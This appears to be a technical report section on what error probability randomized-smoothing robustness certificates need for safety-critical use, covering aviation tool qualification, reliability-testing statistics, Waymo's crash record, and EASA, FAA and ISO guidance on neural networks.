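AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document* describes five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The presentation *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* shows how the level depends on what the tool does. For level A software, the rules are:

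| What the tool does | Required level |
|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 |
| Checks the software, and its results justify dropping other verification or development work | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, but its results justify dropping only the check it automates | TQL-5 |

A program that runs CERTIFY in the laboratory would fall into one of the last two rows. But PREDICT runs during flight as part of the airborne software, so its code, including the random number generator, has to meet that software's assurance level.

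Qualification could deal with many of the problems in the experiments on real software, such as unsound rounding or a poor source of random numbers. It does not remove α, because a certifier that errs with probability α is working as specified. A deterministic verifier's method satisfies DO-333, but its code is hard to qualify because it is often long and developers keep changing it to make it faster. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated having such a tool write out its proof, so that only a small program that checks the proof has to be qualified. Several neural network verifiers can already produce such proofs.

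### Converting α into errors per hour

The standards assign no official role to α, but an engineer can still compare it with their numerical limits. Suppose a vehicle's smoothed classifier makes 30 predictions a second, or 108,000 an hour, with fresh noise each time. The expected number of sampling errors per hour is at most 108,000 times α, even if the errors are not independent. At α = 0.001, that is at most 108 expected errors an hour. The true number would normally be much lower, since α is only an upper limit.

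To keep sampling errors below 10⁻⁹ per hour, α must be at most 10⁻⁹ divided by 108,000, which is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. The table shows how many noisy copies CERTIFY would then need to keep the radius it gets with 100,000 copies at α = 0.001.

| Limit per hour | Example of its use | Required α | Copies needed if all agree | Copies needed if 80% agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | Major failures in aviation | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 330,000 | 430,000 |
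| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous failures in aviation | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 400,000 | 520,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | Hardware failures at level D of ISO 26262 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 430,000 | 570,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic failures in aviation | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 470,000 | 610,000 |

Meeting the strictest limit therefore takes less than five times the usual number of copies when they all agree, and about six times when 80% agree. Alternatively, 100,000 copies that all agree would meet the limit at a radius of 3.41σ, about a tenth smaller than before.

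A safety engineer would probably give sampling only a small part of the total allowance. If that part is 1%, the required α falls by another factor of 100, to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the number of copies needed when all agree rises from 470,000 to about 530,000.

Certifying every frame would still be impractical, mainly because certification takes so many runs of the network even at the customary α. At 30 frames a second, that setting needs 3 million runs per second, or about 3,300 of the graphics cards that Cohen and colleagues used in 2019. The aviation limit raises this to about 15,000 cards. A system that needs only labels could use 100 copies of each frame, which a handful of those cards could process. At the aviation limit, the leading class would need 88 of the 100 votes instead of 67, so PREDICT would abstain more often.

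### Why a small α does not meet the aviation target

An aircraft with α at 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ would meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for sampling errors, but the aviation limit covers every cause of the failure condition. The largest cause is likely to be the smoothed classifier's own mistakes. Even if it classified 99.99% of frames correctly, far more than the 67% that Cohen and colleagues reached on ImageNet, it would be wrong about 11 times an hour at 30 frames a second. If each wrong answer led to a catastrophe, the failure rate would be about ten billion times the limit.

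Other aircraft systems may catch many of these mistakes, but successive frames usually show almost the same scene, so a network that misreads one frame may misread the next hundred.

The certificate also does not cover perturbations larger than its radius. If heavy rain or glare pushes the image beyond the radius once in 10,000 hours, and the network then gives a dangerous answer, that cause alone adds 10⁻⁴ per hour to the failure rate. The FAA usually expects engineers to assign a probability of 1 to conditions an aircraft is designed for, such as flying in cloud. So a manufacturer could not dismiss ordinary bad weather as unlikely just because it lies outside the certified radius.

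Abstentions also count as failures, because the FAA's definition of failure includes loss of function as well as malfunction. If the crew or the autopilot depends on the network's answer, an abstention may be as dangerous as a wrong answer.

Deterministic certificates have the same gaps. Replacing an α of 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ with zero would remove at most one error per billion hours, while the classifier in the example makes 11 mistakes per hour.

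A manufacturer also couldn't solve the problem by installing several copies of the same network. When the smoothed classifier is wrong about a scene, all the copies will tend to be wrong, even if they use separate noise and so rarely make the same sampling error on the same frame. The FAA would treat this as a single failure. The second source of information has to be independent, such as radar or satellite navigation.

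The network's own target can also be less strict when an independent source checks its output. For this reason, the runway detector that Durand and colleagues studied is allowed to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches. If an approach lasts four minutes, the detector makes 7,200 predictions at 30 a second, and an α of about 10⁻⁸ keeps sampling errors within that limit. When all copies agree, this α requires less than three times the usual number of copies.

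This calculation doesn't cover deliberate attacks. Both the FAA and EASA exclude sabotage from the external events a safety assessment must consider, and separate standards cover the security of aircraft systems. A certificate against the worst possible perturbation could be useful evidence for security, because no one can assign a reliable probability to an attack. To meet the hourly target, the manufacturer still has to show how often the smoothed classifier gives a dangerous answer in ordinary use, and no choice of α limits that rate.

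## How low a failure rate testing and service can show

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers also need other evidence, such as a proof, and must judge how likely that evidence is to be wrong. This judgement turns even a deterministic certificate into a probabilistic claim. The certification error α is then one of several sources of doubt, and making it much smaller than the others barely reduces the total doubt.

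### Failure-free testing

Software can have a failure rate even though its faults are present from the first day. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, that the situations a program encounters occur at random, so the failures they trigger do too.

The zero-failure bound applies to hours of operation as well as to noisy images. To show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tester needs ln(100)/10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 billion, hours without a failure. One machine would take about 525,000 years to reach that total. Ten thousand machines running continuously would still need about 53 years, and manufacturers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system.

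A Bayesian analysis gives a similar answer. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and updates by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability that the program will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it has already run, so an even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion hours without a failure first.

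Testing is practical for less demanding targets. For a system that acts only on demand, about 46,000 realistic tests without a failure would show, with 99% confidence, that it fails at most once in 10,000 demands. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top safety level but states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

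### Why the usual shortcuts fail

One shortcut is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. Finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second, because the remaining faults would rarely cause failures.

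Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the old one, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free time restarts after every change.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the combined system fails about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. If their failures aren't independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the rate could be anything up to about 10⁻² an hour.

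Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases and found many more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others and tend to cause failures in every team's version. Separately trained neural networks probably have the same weakness, since a blurred or unusual image is hard for all of them.

Ordinary testing also cannot show that versions are independent enough. Suppose each version fails 10⁻⁵ times an hour, and two fail together 10⁻⁷ times an hour. A century of testing would probably include no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate several hundredfold.

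### The record of a driverless fleet

Autonomous cars have a less demanding target, because the human drivers they would replace have accidents fairly often. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

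That figure assumes a perfect record. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human rate, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. More common harms require much less driving. For example, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo's robotaxi fleet has now almost reached the 275 million miles. The company, owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, counting crashes regardless of who caused them.

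| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. The figures are Waymo's own, and the company acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. For example, the human benchmarks leave out freeways, and only the any-injury benchmark corrects for crashes not reported to the police.

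Other studies, covering fewer miles, also found that Waymo's cars had fewer crashes or injuries than human drivers. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently analysed about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall, although in Austin the robotaxis had a higher rate than human drivers.

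Waymo's record to June 2026 cannot show that its fleet causes fewer deaths than the national average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately, but its count of about three serious crashes includes any that were fatal. If none was, the 95% upper limit on the rate of fatal crashes is 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the average. If all three were, the limit is 2.9. To show a rate below the average, a fleet would need about 435 million miles with one fatal crash, or about 710 million with three.

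The targets in safety rules would take more driving to demonstrate. At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's record amounts to about 11 million hours. Meeting the EU's indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours, or about 750 million miles, without a death. Showing the aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 99% confidence would take 115 billion miles, more than 400 times the present record.

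These calculations also treat the fleet as one unchanging system, but Waymo keeps changing the software. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports a recall after several robotaxis drove past ramp closures into construction sites. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator began examining whether an earlier software fix had stopped robotaxis from passing stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had fully deployed the fix.

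Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions from the school bus fault, so a crash rate would not reveal it. The fault is systematic and its trigger is common, but it does harm only when a child steps out at the wrong moment. Driving records also contain little or no information about deliberate attacks. Even a billion safe miles would not show how the car responds to attempts to fool its cameras if nobody has tried.

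### Starting from a belief in perfection

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who claims ultra-high reliability before a system enters service must start with a strong, well-founded belief that the system is that reliable. A proof can supply grounds for that belief, but it supports the claim that a certain kind of failure can never happen rather than giving a failure rate.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, turn this into a calculation. They call software perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs, and ask how probable it is that a given program is perfect. For a single system, the chance of failure on one demand is then

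(chance that it is imperfect) × (chance that it fails if imperfect).

The idea grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, and it was only required to fail less than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

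The plant is in danger only if both systems fail on the same demand. A perfect backup never fails, and Littlewood and Rushby conservatively assume that an imperfect one fails whenever the main system does. A dangerous failure then requires the main system to fail and the backup to be imperfect. The backup's imperfection is a fixed property of its design, so it has no bearing on whether the main system fails on a given demand, and an engineer can multiply the two probabilities. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance of a dangerous failure is at most 1 in 100,000.

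This avoids the problem with voting programs, where both probabilities concern failures on the same inputs. It still leaves doubts that apply to both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate allowance for these doubts and suggest 10⁻⁵. In this example, that allowance doubles the total.

A valid proof does not guarantee that software is perfect, because it only shows that the software meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. A proof therefore enters the calculation as a probability of perfection below one, even if the proof method is sound and involves no sampling.

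### Combining belief with testing

Conservative Bayesian inference combines a partial belief with test results and assumes the worst about everything the belief leaves open. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops this kind of reasoning for experts who can state their confidence in a claim but little else.

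Suppose an assessor is 99.99% sure that a system is perfect and has no view about how often it would fail if it were not. The system then runs for t hours without a failure. A very high failure rate would have shown up in that time, and a very low one would rarely cause a failure in the next hour, so the worst case is a rate of about one failure every t hours. In that case, the chance of failure in the next hour is about 0.0001/(et), where e is about 2.72.

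The table shows how long the system must run before this chance falls to 10⁻⁹. (The figures follow from the formula, except the first, which uses Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior opinion.)

| Initial belief that the system is perfect | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| No opinion | 1 billion |
| 90% | 39 million |
| 99% | 3.7 million |
| 99.99% | 37,000 |

A fleet of 100 machines could complete 37,000 hours in about two weeks. The test is this short only because the assessor is already 99.99% confident before it starts. If the assessor should have been only 99% confident, the test needs a hundred times as many hours.

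A high probability that a system is perfect also limits the total risk over any length of service. In the fleet of 1,000 aircraft described earlier, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a 9% chance of at least one catastrophe in 30 years. If the assessor is right to be 99.99% sure that the system is perfect, the chance of any failure is at most 0.01%, however long the fleet flies. But if the system is imperfect, every aircraft has the same fault.

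A robustness certificate supports only part of such a belief, because a perfect vision system would also have to be right about every scene that matters for safety. A smoothed classifier that draws fresh noise for each prediction cannot be perfect in the strict sense, since every draw has some tiny chance of misleading it. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the method to "quasi-perfect" systems, whose chance of failure is extremely small instead of zero, and this description fits smoothing better.

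### Adding α to the other doubts

The same reasoning shows how small α needs to be. Let d be the probability that a certificate is misleading for a reason other than sampling error, such as a bug in the certifier, a faulty processor, a deployed network that differs from the certified one, or a distance limit too small for the disturbances the system will meet. By the union bound, the total doubt is at most α + d. A deterministic certificate has an α of zero, so its total doubt is d.

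One example is d = 10⁻⁴. The last column assumes that all noisy copies agree and that the certifier keeps the radius of 3.81σ.

| α | Total doubt, at most | Share due to α | Noisy copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.0011 | 91% | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000101 | 1% | 200,000 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.000100000001... | 0.000001% | 400,000 |
| 0 (deterministic) | 0.0001 | None | None |

Lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ doubles the computation and reduces the total doubt by a factor of eleven. Lowering it further to 10⁻¹² doubles the computation again but removes less than 1% of the remaining doubt. Switching from 10⁻⁶ to a deterministic certificate with the same d also removes less than 1%. An engineer who has reached 10⁻⁶ would do better to reduce d, for instance by having a second team write the certifier independently.

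The two methods can have different values of d, though, because CERTIFY is simpler than most deterministic verifiers and can run the deployed software itself. If careful engineering reduces d to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for smoothing while the verifier's d remains 10⁻⁴, a smoothing certificate with α = 10⁻⁶ is about half as likely to be wrong as the deterministic one. With the customary α of 0.001, it would be about ten times as likely to be wrong.

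The point at which lowering α stops helping also depends on the number of certificates. Each certificate adds its own α, while the doubt about a bug in the certifier counts only once because all the certificates share it. A system that issues 108,000 certificates an hour for 10,000 hours issues about a billion. At α = 10⁻¹², their probabilities of sampling error add up to about 10⁻³, ten times the d in the example. Keeping that total to 1% of d requires an α of about 10⁻¹⁵, which takes about five times the usual number of noisy copies.

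### Objections to the sum

The weakness is that nobody knows how to measure d. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that engineers could in principle assign a failure probability to a proof, but would find the figure hard to justify. Even if a proof is known to be wrong, the system's failure rate could be high or negligible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

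The verification competition has produced too few results to fill this gap. Showing with 99.9% confidence that a verifier's rate of false proofs is below 10⁻⁴ would take about 69,000 proofs, all known to be correct, but the leading tools each produced fewer than 2,000 in 2026. Even that many proofs would address only the doubt about the tool, not the other doubts in d.

Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly refuse to accept claims of a failure probability below around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, whatever the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini reject a single limit for every system because the available evidence differs so much from case to case. They also describe respected practitioners who oppose any use of probabilities for design faults because they think such figures encourage self-deception.

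The objection is serious for anyone who wants to quote α + d as the risk of a product, but it matters much less for choosing α. An assessor who would never believe a d below 10⁻⁵ can set α to 10⁻⁷ for a single certificate, and sampling error will then be unimportant whatever the true value of d. This takes little more than twice the usual computation, so the exact figure is hardly worth arguing about.

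A more philosophical objection is that α and d are different kinds of probability. α limits how often a procedure goes wrong over repeated random draws, whatever anyone believes. d is an assessor's degree of belief about something fixed, since the certifier either has a bug or does not. Littlewood and Rushby separate these two kinds of uncertainty in their analysis, and say that the figures assessors supply represent beliefs about the world, not facts about it.

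The two can still be added before the certifier runs. If an assessor knows that a procedure errs with probability at most α on any input, they have good reason to adopt α as their degree of belief that the coming draw will produce an error. The sum is then their degree of belief that the certifier will issue a misleading certificate.

After the certifier issues a certificate, the assessor should divide the sum of α and d by the prior probability that it would issue one. If that probability was 50%, the doubt at most doubles. If the assessor expected only one input in a hundred to pass, a sum of 10⁻⁴ becomes 1%, because a broken certifier could also explain such an unlikely pass. The division raises α and d by the same factor, so α = 10⁻⁶ still contributes only about 1% of the doubt when d is 10⁻⁴.

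## What regulators now ask of neural networks

Aviation authorities accept statistical evidence about neural networks, but their safety and robustness objectives don't specify how high the confidence must be. For now, the authorities also bar networks from the most critical functions regardless of the evidence, so replacing a smoothing certificate with a deterministic one would not get a network approved for those functions.

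### EASA's guidance and its legal status

In March 2024 EASA published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, which sets objectives for companies that want approval for a system containing a trained network. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. EASA suggests ways to meet each objective, which it calls anticipated means of compliance.

The paper is not binding, and EASA states that it is not yet definitive guidance. But EASA can refer to it when setting the terms of a certification project. According to its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA was already applying its first two concept papers this way through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product because existing rules do not cover its new features.

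### From test results to a failure probability

Conventional safety assessments do not assign a failure rate to software. Issue 02 departs from this for machine learning. If the safety assessment needs numbers, the network's performance metrics should give "a conservative estimation" of how likely each type of failure is. EASA illustrates how an applicant could do this, in steps that include the following:

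1. List the ways in which the network can fail.
2. Choose metrics that capture these failures, and set thresholds that meet the safety objectives.
3. Work out what the measured results imply about the probability of each failure.
4. Add a margin, because the network may do worse on new data than on the data used to develop it.
5. Allow for later processing, such as software that filters out isolated errors.
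6. Look for operating conditions in which errors are concentrated, and deal with them separately.

EASA does not define "conservative" in this objective. Suppose a runway detector misses the runway in 3 of 10,000 independent test images, an observed rate of 0.03%. The upper confidence limit is 0.078% at 95% confidence and 0.13% at 99.9%. Both limits are conservative compared with the observed rate, but if the threshold were 0.1%, the detector would pass at 95% confidence and fail at 99.9%.

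The margin in step 4 depends on a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network performs on new data from the same source. EASA describes such bounds as holding for almost all data sets, on average over all inputs. Like α, "almost all data sets" allows for a small chance that the data were misleading. The important difference from smoothing is that these bounds hold on average over all inputs, while smoothing's guarantee applies to each input separately.

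A network's average error can hide a dangerous weakness. If fog appears in 1% of images and the network gets 20% of those wrong, but only 0.1% of the rest, its average error is 0.3%. EASA warns applicants to take this averaging into account, and step 6 would reveal the fog problem.

The choice of bound can matter as much as the confidence level. Suppose a network makes 100 errors on 100,000 fresh test images, a rate of 0.1%. At 99.9% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality limits the true rate to 0.69%, while the exact binomial calculation gives a limit of about 0.13%. EASA expects some bounds to require excessive margins, and suggests finding a stronger bound or changing the system's design.

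Formal methods may offer another way to obtain these bounds. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* describes a method from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that aims for a mathematical guarantee rather than the usual statistical bounds, which come with a confidence level.

In a footnote in Issue 02, EASA calls the connection between probability in machine learning and safety analysis "challenging" and a matter for further investigation.

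### Where a robustness certificate could help

Several objectives in Issue 02 concern what happens when a network's input changes. None of them mentions randomized smoothing, so the last column is an inference from their wording.

| Objective | What the applicant should show | What a smoothing certificate could add |
|---|---|---|
| LM-12, IMP-09 | The network is stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout its operating conditions | Evidence around the inputs tested |
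| LM-13, IMP-10 | The network is robust in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog | Little for weather, more for small deliberate changes |
| IMP-06 | Converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not harmed its properties | A repeat of the certification on the converted network |
| IS-03 | Protections against attacks on the network are effective | A guarantee against attacks within the radius |

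For LM-13, EASA calls formal methods promising but says they currently appear to be "limited to local evaluations". Smoothing certificates are also local, so neither kind of certificate can cover every condition in which an aircraft might fly. EASA's example of using formal methods under this objective is a search for adversarial inputs, which the developer then adds to the training data. This improves the network but does not produce a certificate.

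Smoothing could have an advantage under IMP-06. EASA expects that special methods, such as formal methods, will be needed to show that conversion preserved the network's properties. CERTIFY can instead run the converted network on the aircraft's computer. If that computer managed 100 runs a second, a certificate based on 100,000 noisy copies would take about 17 minutes, and certifying 1,000 test images would take about 12 days. That is slow but feasible before the product enters service.

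Smoothing in flight is harder to approve. It requires running the network many times for every prediction, which favours graphics processors, and EASA says these processors need guidance that does not yet exist. One concern is that their internal timing can be unpredictable.

Of EASA's objectives, the security ones best suit a worst-case certificate. EASA asks applicants to consider evasion attacks, which use adversarial perturbations, and to verify that their protections work. It adds that no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in all cases. Within its stated radius, a smoothing certificate would give an assessor much better evidence than a list of failed attacks, though it would not cover all cases either.

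### Trials of formal methods

*ForMuLA*, a 2023 study by EASA and Collins Aerospace, tried formal methods on a network that uses sensor readings to estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. A small measurement error should not change the estimate much, and the estimate should fall as signs of wear increase. Verification tools could prove properties like these around individual inputs, but this became harder as more readings varied at once. The study showed that formal methods can provide useful evidence for a small network, but not a proof for all operating conditions.

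EASA also sponsored MLEAP, a two-year research project on approving machine learning that covered generalisation, data completeness and robustness (EASA, 2026). EASA left several details of the robustness and generalisation objectives in Issue 02 to be refined with the project's results. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes MLEAP as a source of practical methods and tools, but does not derive an acceptable error probability from it.

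Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, avoid both sampling and formal proof by checking every input on a grid. They work with HCAS and VCAS, simplified research versions of systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft by turning or by climbing and descending. The correct advice for each situation is already stored in a large table. The network's job is to compress this table so that it fits on an aircraft's computer. A Safety Net then works as follows:

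1. Train the network on every entry in the table.
2. Run it on every entry and compare its advice with the correct advice.
3. Store the correct advice for each entry that the network gets wrong in a smaller table.
4. In flight, look up the situation in the smaller table first, and use the network only if it is not there.

The combined system gives the correct advice at every point on the grid, however inaccurate the network is. A less accurate network needs a larger table of exceptions. With well-chosen designs, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the data. The combined system was nearly a thousand times smaller than the original table for HCAS, and more than ten times smaller for VCAS.

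| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Type of advice | Turn left or right | Climb or descend |
| Separate networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | About 2.2 million | About 36 million |

Checking one HCAS network completely takes fewer runs than the 100,000 that CERTIFY usually uses for a single image, so smoothing has no advantage here.

The guarantee applies only to the grid points, and the positions of two real aircraft will nearly always fall between them. An earlier Safety Net by other researchers addressed this by dividing a reduced version of the problem into 304,000 boxes and using formal tools to compare the network with the table throughout each box. Boxes where the tools could not confirm agreement went into the table of exceptions. That study covered only one value of the time to closest approach and one fixed speed for each aircraft.

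Memory also becomes a problem on larger grids. Christensen and colleagues say that the full collision-avoidance systems have up to 10,000 times as many states as the simplified ones. If a full vertical system had 10,000 times as many points as VCAS and its networks got only 0.1% of them wrong, the table of exceptions would need about 365 million entries. At one byte each, these would fill most of the 512 megabytes on the paper's example of a recent flight computer, and recording which situation each entry belongs to would take more memory.

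The method is infeasible for camera images. There are more than 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible 224 by 224 colour images with 256 levels per value. There is also no table of correct answers to compress, because nobody has labelled every possible runway image.

The paper is inconsistent about what EASA requires. Its abstract presents fully correct outputs across the grid as an EASA requirement, but its introduction says Safety Nets exceed EASA's requirements. The introduction is closer to Issue 02, which allows applicants to estimate failure probabilities from performance metrics.

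### The limit on critical functions

EASA will initially accept only networks whose parts are below development assurance levels A and B, the levels usually associated with catastrophic and hazardous failures. It cites limited experience with the guidance and the current lack of agreed means of compliance for some of the hardest objectives at those levels. It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

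Even a network that had passed an exhaustive check could not be assigned level A or B under this guidance. This limit applies to the network's level, not to the whole aircraft, so a level C network may still be able to work alongside an independent conventional system that carries the higher level.

Sampling error is not the main obstacle at level C. In the earlier calculation, when all the noisy copies agreed, meeting the limit for major failures required only about 3.3 times the customary number of copies.

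### Draft European rules

EASA is turning its guidance into formal rules in two stages. The first is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which was published in November 2025 and has no legal force yet. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal planned for 2026 would apply the general framework to the rules of each branch of aviation.

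The draft keeps the focus on systems that assist people or work with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it classifies AI systems by their level of authority and adjusts assurance requirements according to each system's effect on safety.

120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website for drone pilots, says that the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that continue learning in service. Risk assessments would express the likelihood of a hazard per operating hour, with "extremely improbable" meaning less than once in a billion hours. This threshold is a failure rate rather than a value for α.

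The draft may relax the earlier limit on critical functions. A summary on the drone website 120magl lists assurance levels from AL2 to AL6. EASA's Issue 02 excluded AL1, AL2 and AL3 on the scale used for some ground systems. If the draft uses the same scale, which it may not, it would now allow AL2 and AL3. However, a drone website's summary is weak evidence for such an important change.

In June 2026 EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds advanced automation, where a person may be remote or absent, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. EASA mentions no change in its announcement to how applicants should handle statistical evidence. Christensen and colleagues note that the draft renumbers the objectives and could still change, so they continue to use Issue 02.

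### The FAA's approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how a company can propose its own method for showing that a new system is safe. If the FAA agrees, it records the method in an Issue Paper, a document used to settle questions the existing guidance does not cover.

Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company described the network's design, its intended operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved a method of compliance. The function was at level D, because it only gives advice and the pilot makes the decision. The project shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, but at that level the FAA did not have to decide how much error it would accept in a more critical function.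 (One of the paper's three authors, Darren Cofer, works for Collins.)

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described characteristics of a trained network for which it expects companies to set requirements and provide evidence. Three of them are relevant to smoothing:

- Expected error is a statistical measure of how wrong the network's predictions are.
- Level of confidence is a quantitative statistical assessment of how good the network's output is.
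- Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes.

The FAA has come closer than EASA to explicitly asking for a confidence level, but the published description gives no minimum value. A company could write a sensitivity requirement that no change with an ℓ2 length below 0.5 may alter the label, and offer smoothing certificates with α = 10⁻⁹ as evidence. This requirement and evidence would fit the FAA's wording, but the description doesn't commit the FAA to accepting them.

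*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 research report in the US national transportation library, evaluates verification methods and describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems confidently. This suggests that the technical questions are still open.

### A joint standard for the lower levels

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a shared standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It could eventually do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary airborne software. Their joint committee dates from 2019, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft. In an August 2025 presentation, the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues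 still described it as forthcoming. EUROCAE plans to publish supporting information for the standard in June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition of the standard will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The committee includes regulators, so this limit reflects a consensus wider than EASA. After publication, the FAA and EASA would each still have to recognise the standard as an acceptable way to meet their rules before it had legal effect.

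The FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and not enough on evaluating the finished network. Smoothing's CERTIFY procedure produces direct evidence about the finished network, so it may fit more easily into the FAA's approach than into a standard built around process.

### International standards, cars and the AI Act

ISO and IEC cover formal and statistical evidence in separate parts of the same standard. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is a guide to using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The part on statistical methods, 24029-3, was still a draft in 2026. Having a separate part recognises statistical methods as a way to assess robustness, but it doesn't make them interchangeable with proofs. Smoothing combines formal and statistical methods, so it doesn't belong entirely to either part.

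In 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification on safety and AI for cars. It adds AI-specific guidance to the existing standards, which cover faults and the limits of functions that work as designed. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) places it among several emerging efforts to extend safety assurance to AI. The same paper describes a growing literature on systems that, like smoothed classifiers, sample their outputs, which makes them hard to assess with traditional safety methods that require a yes-or-no answer.

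The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts that is already law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use and, where appropriate, protect the system against adversarial examples, which the article names. Article 15 sets no numerical limits and does not prescribe a method.

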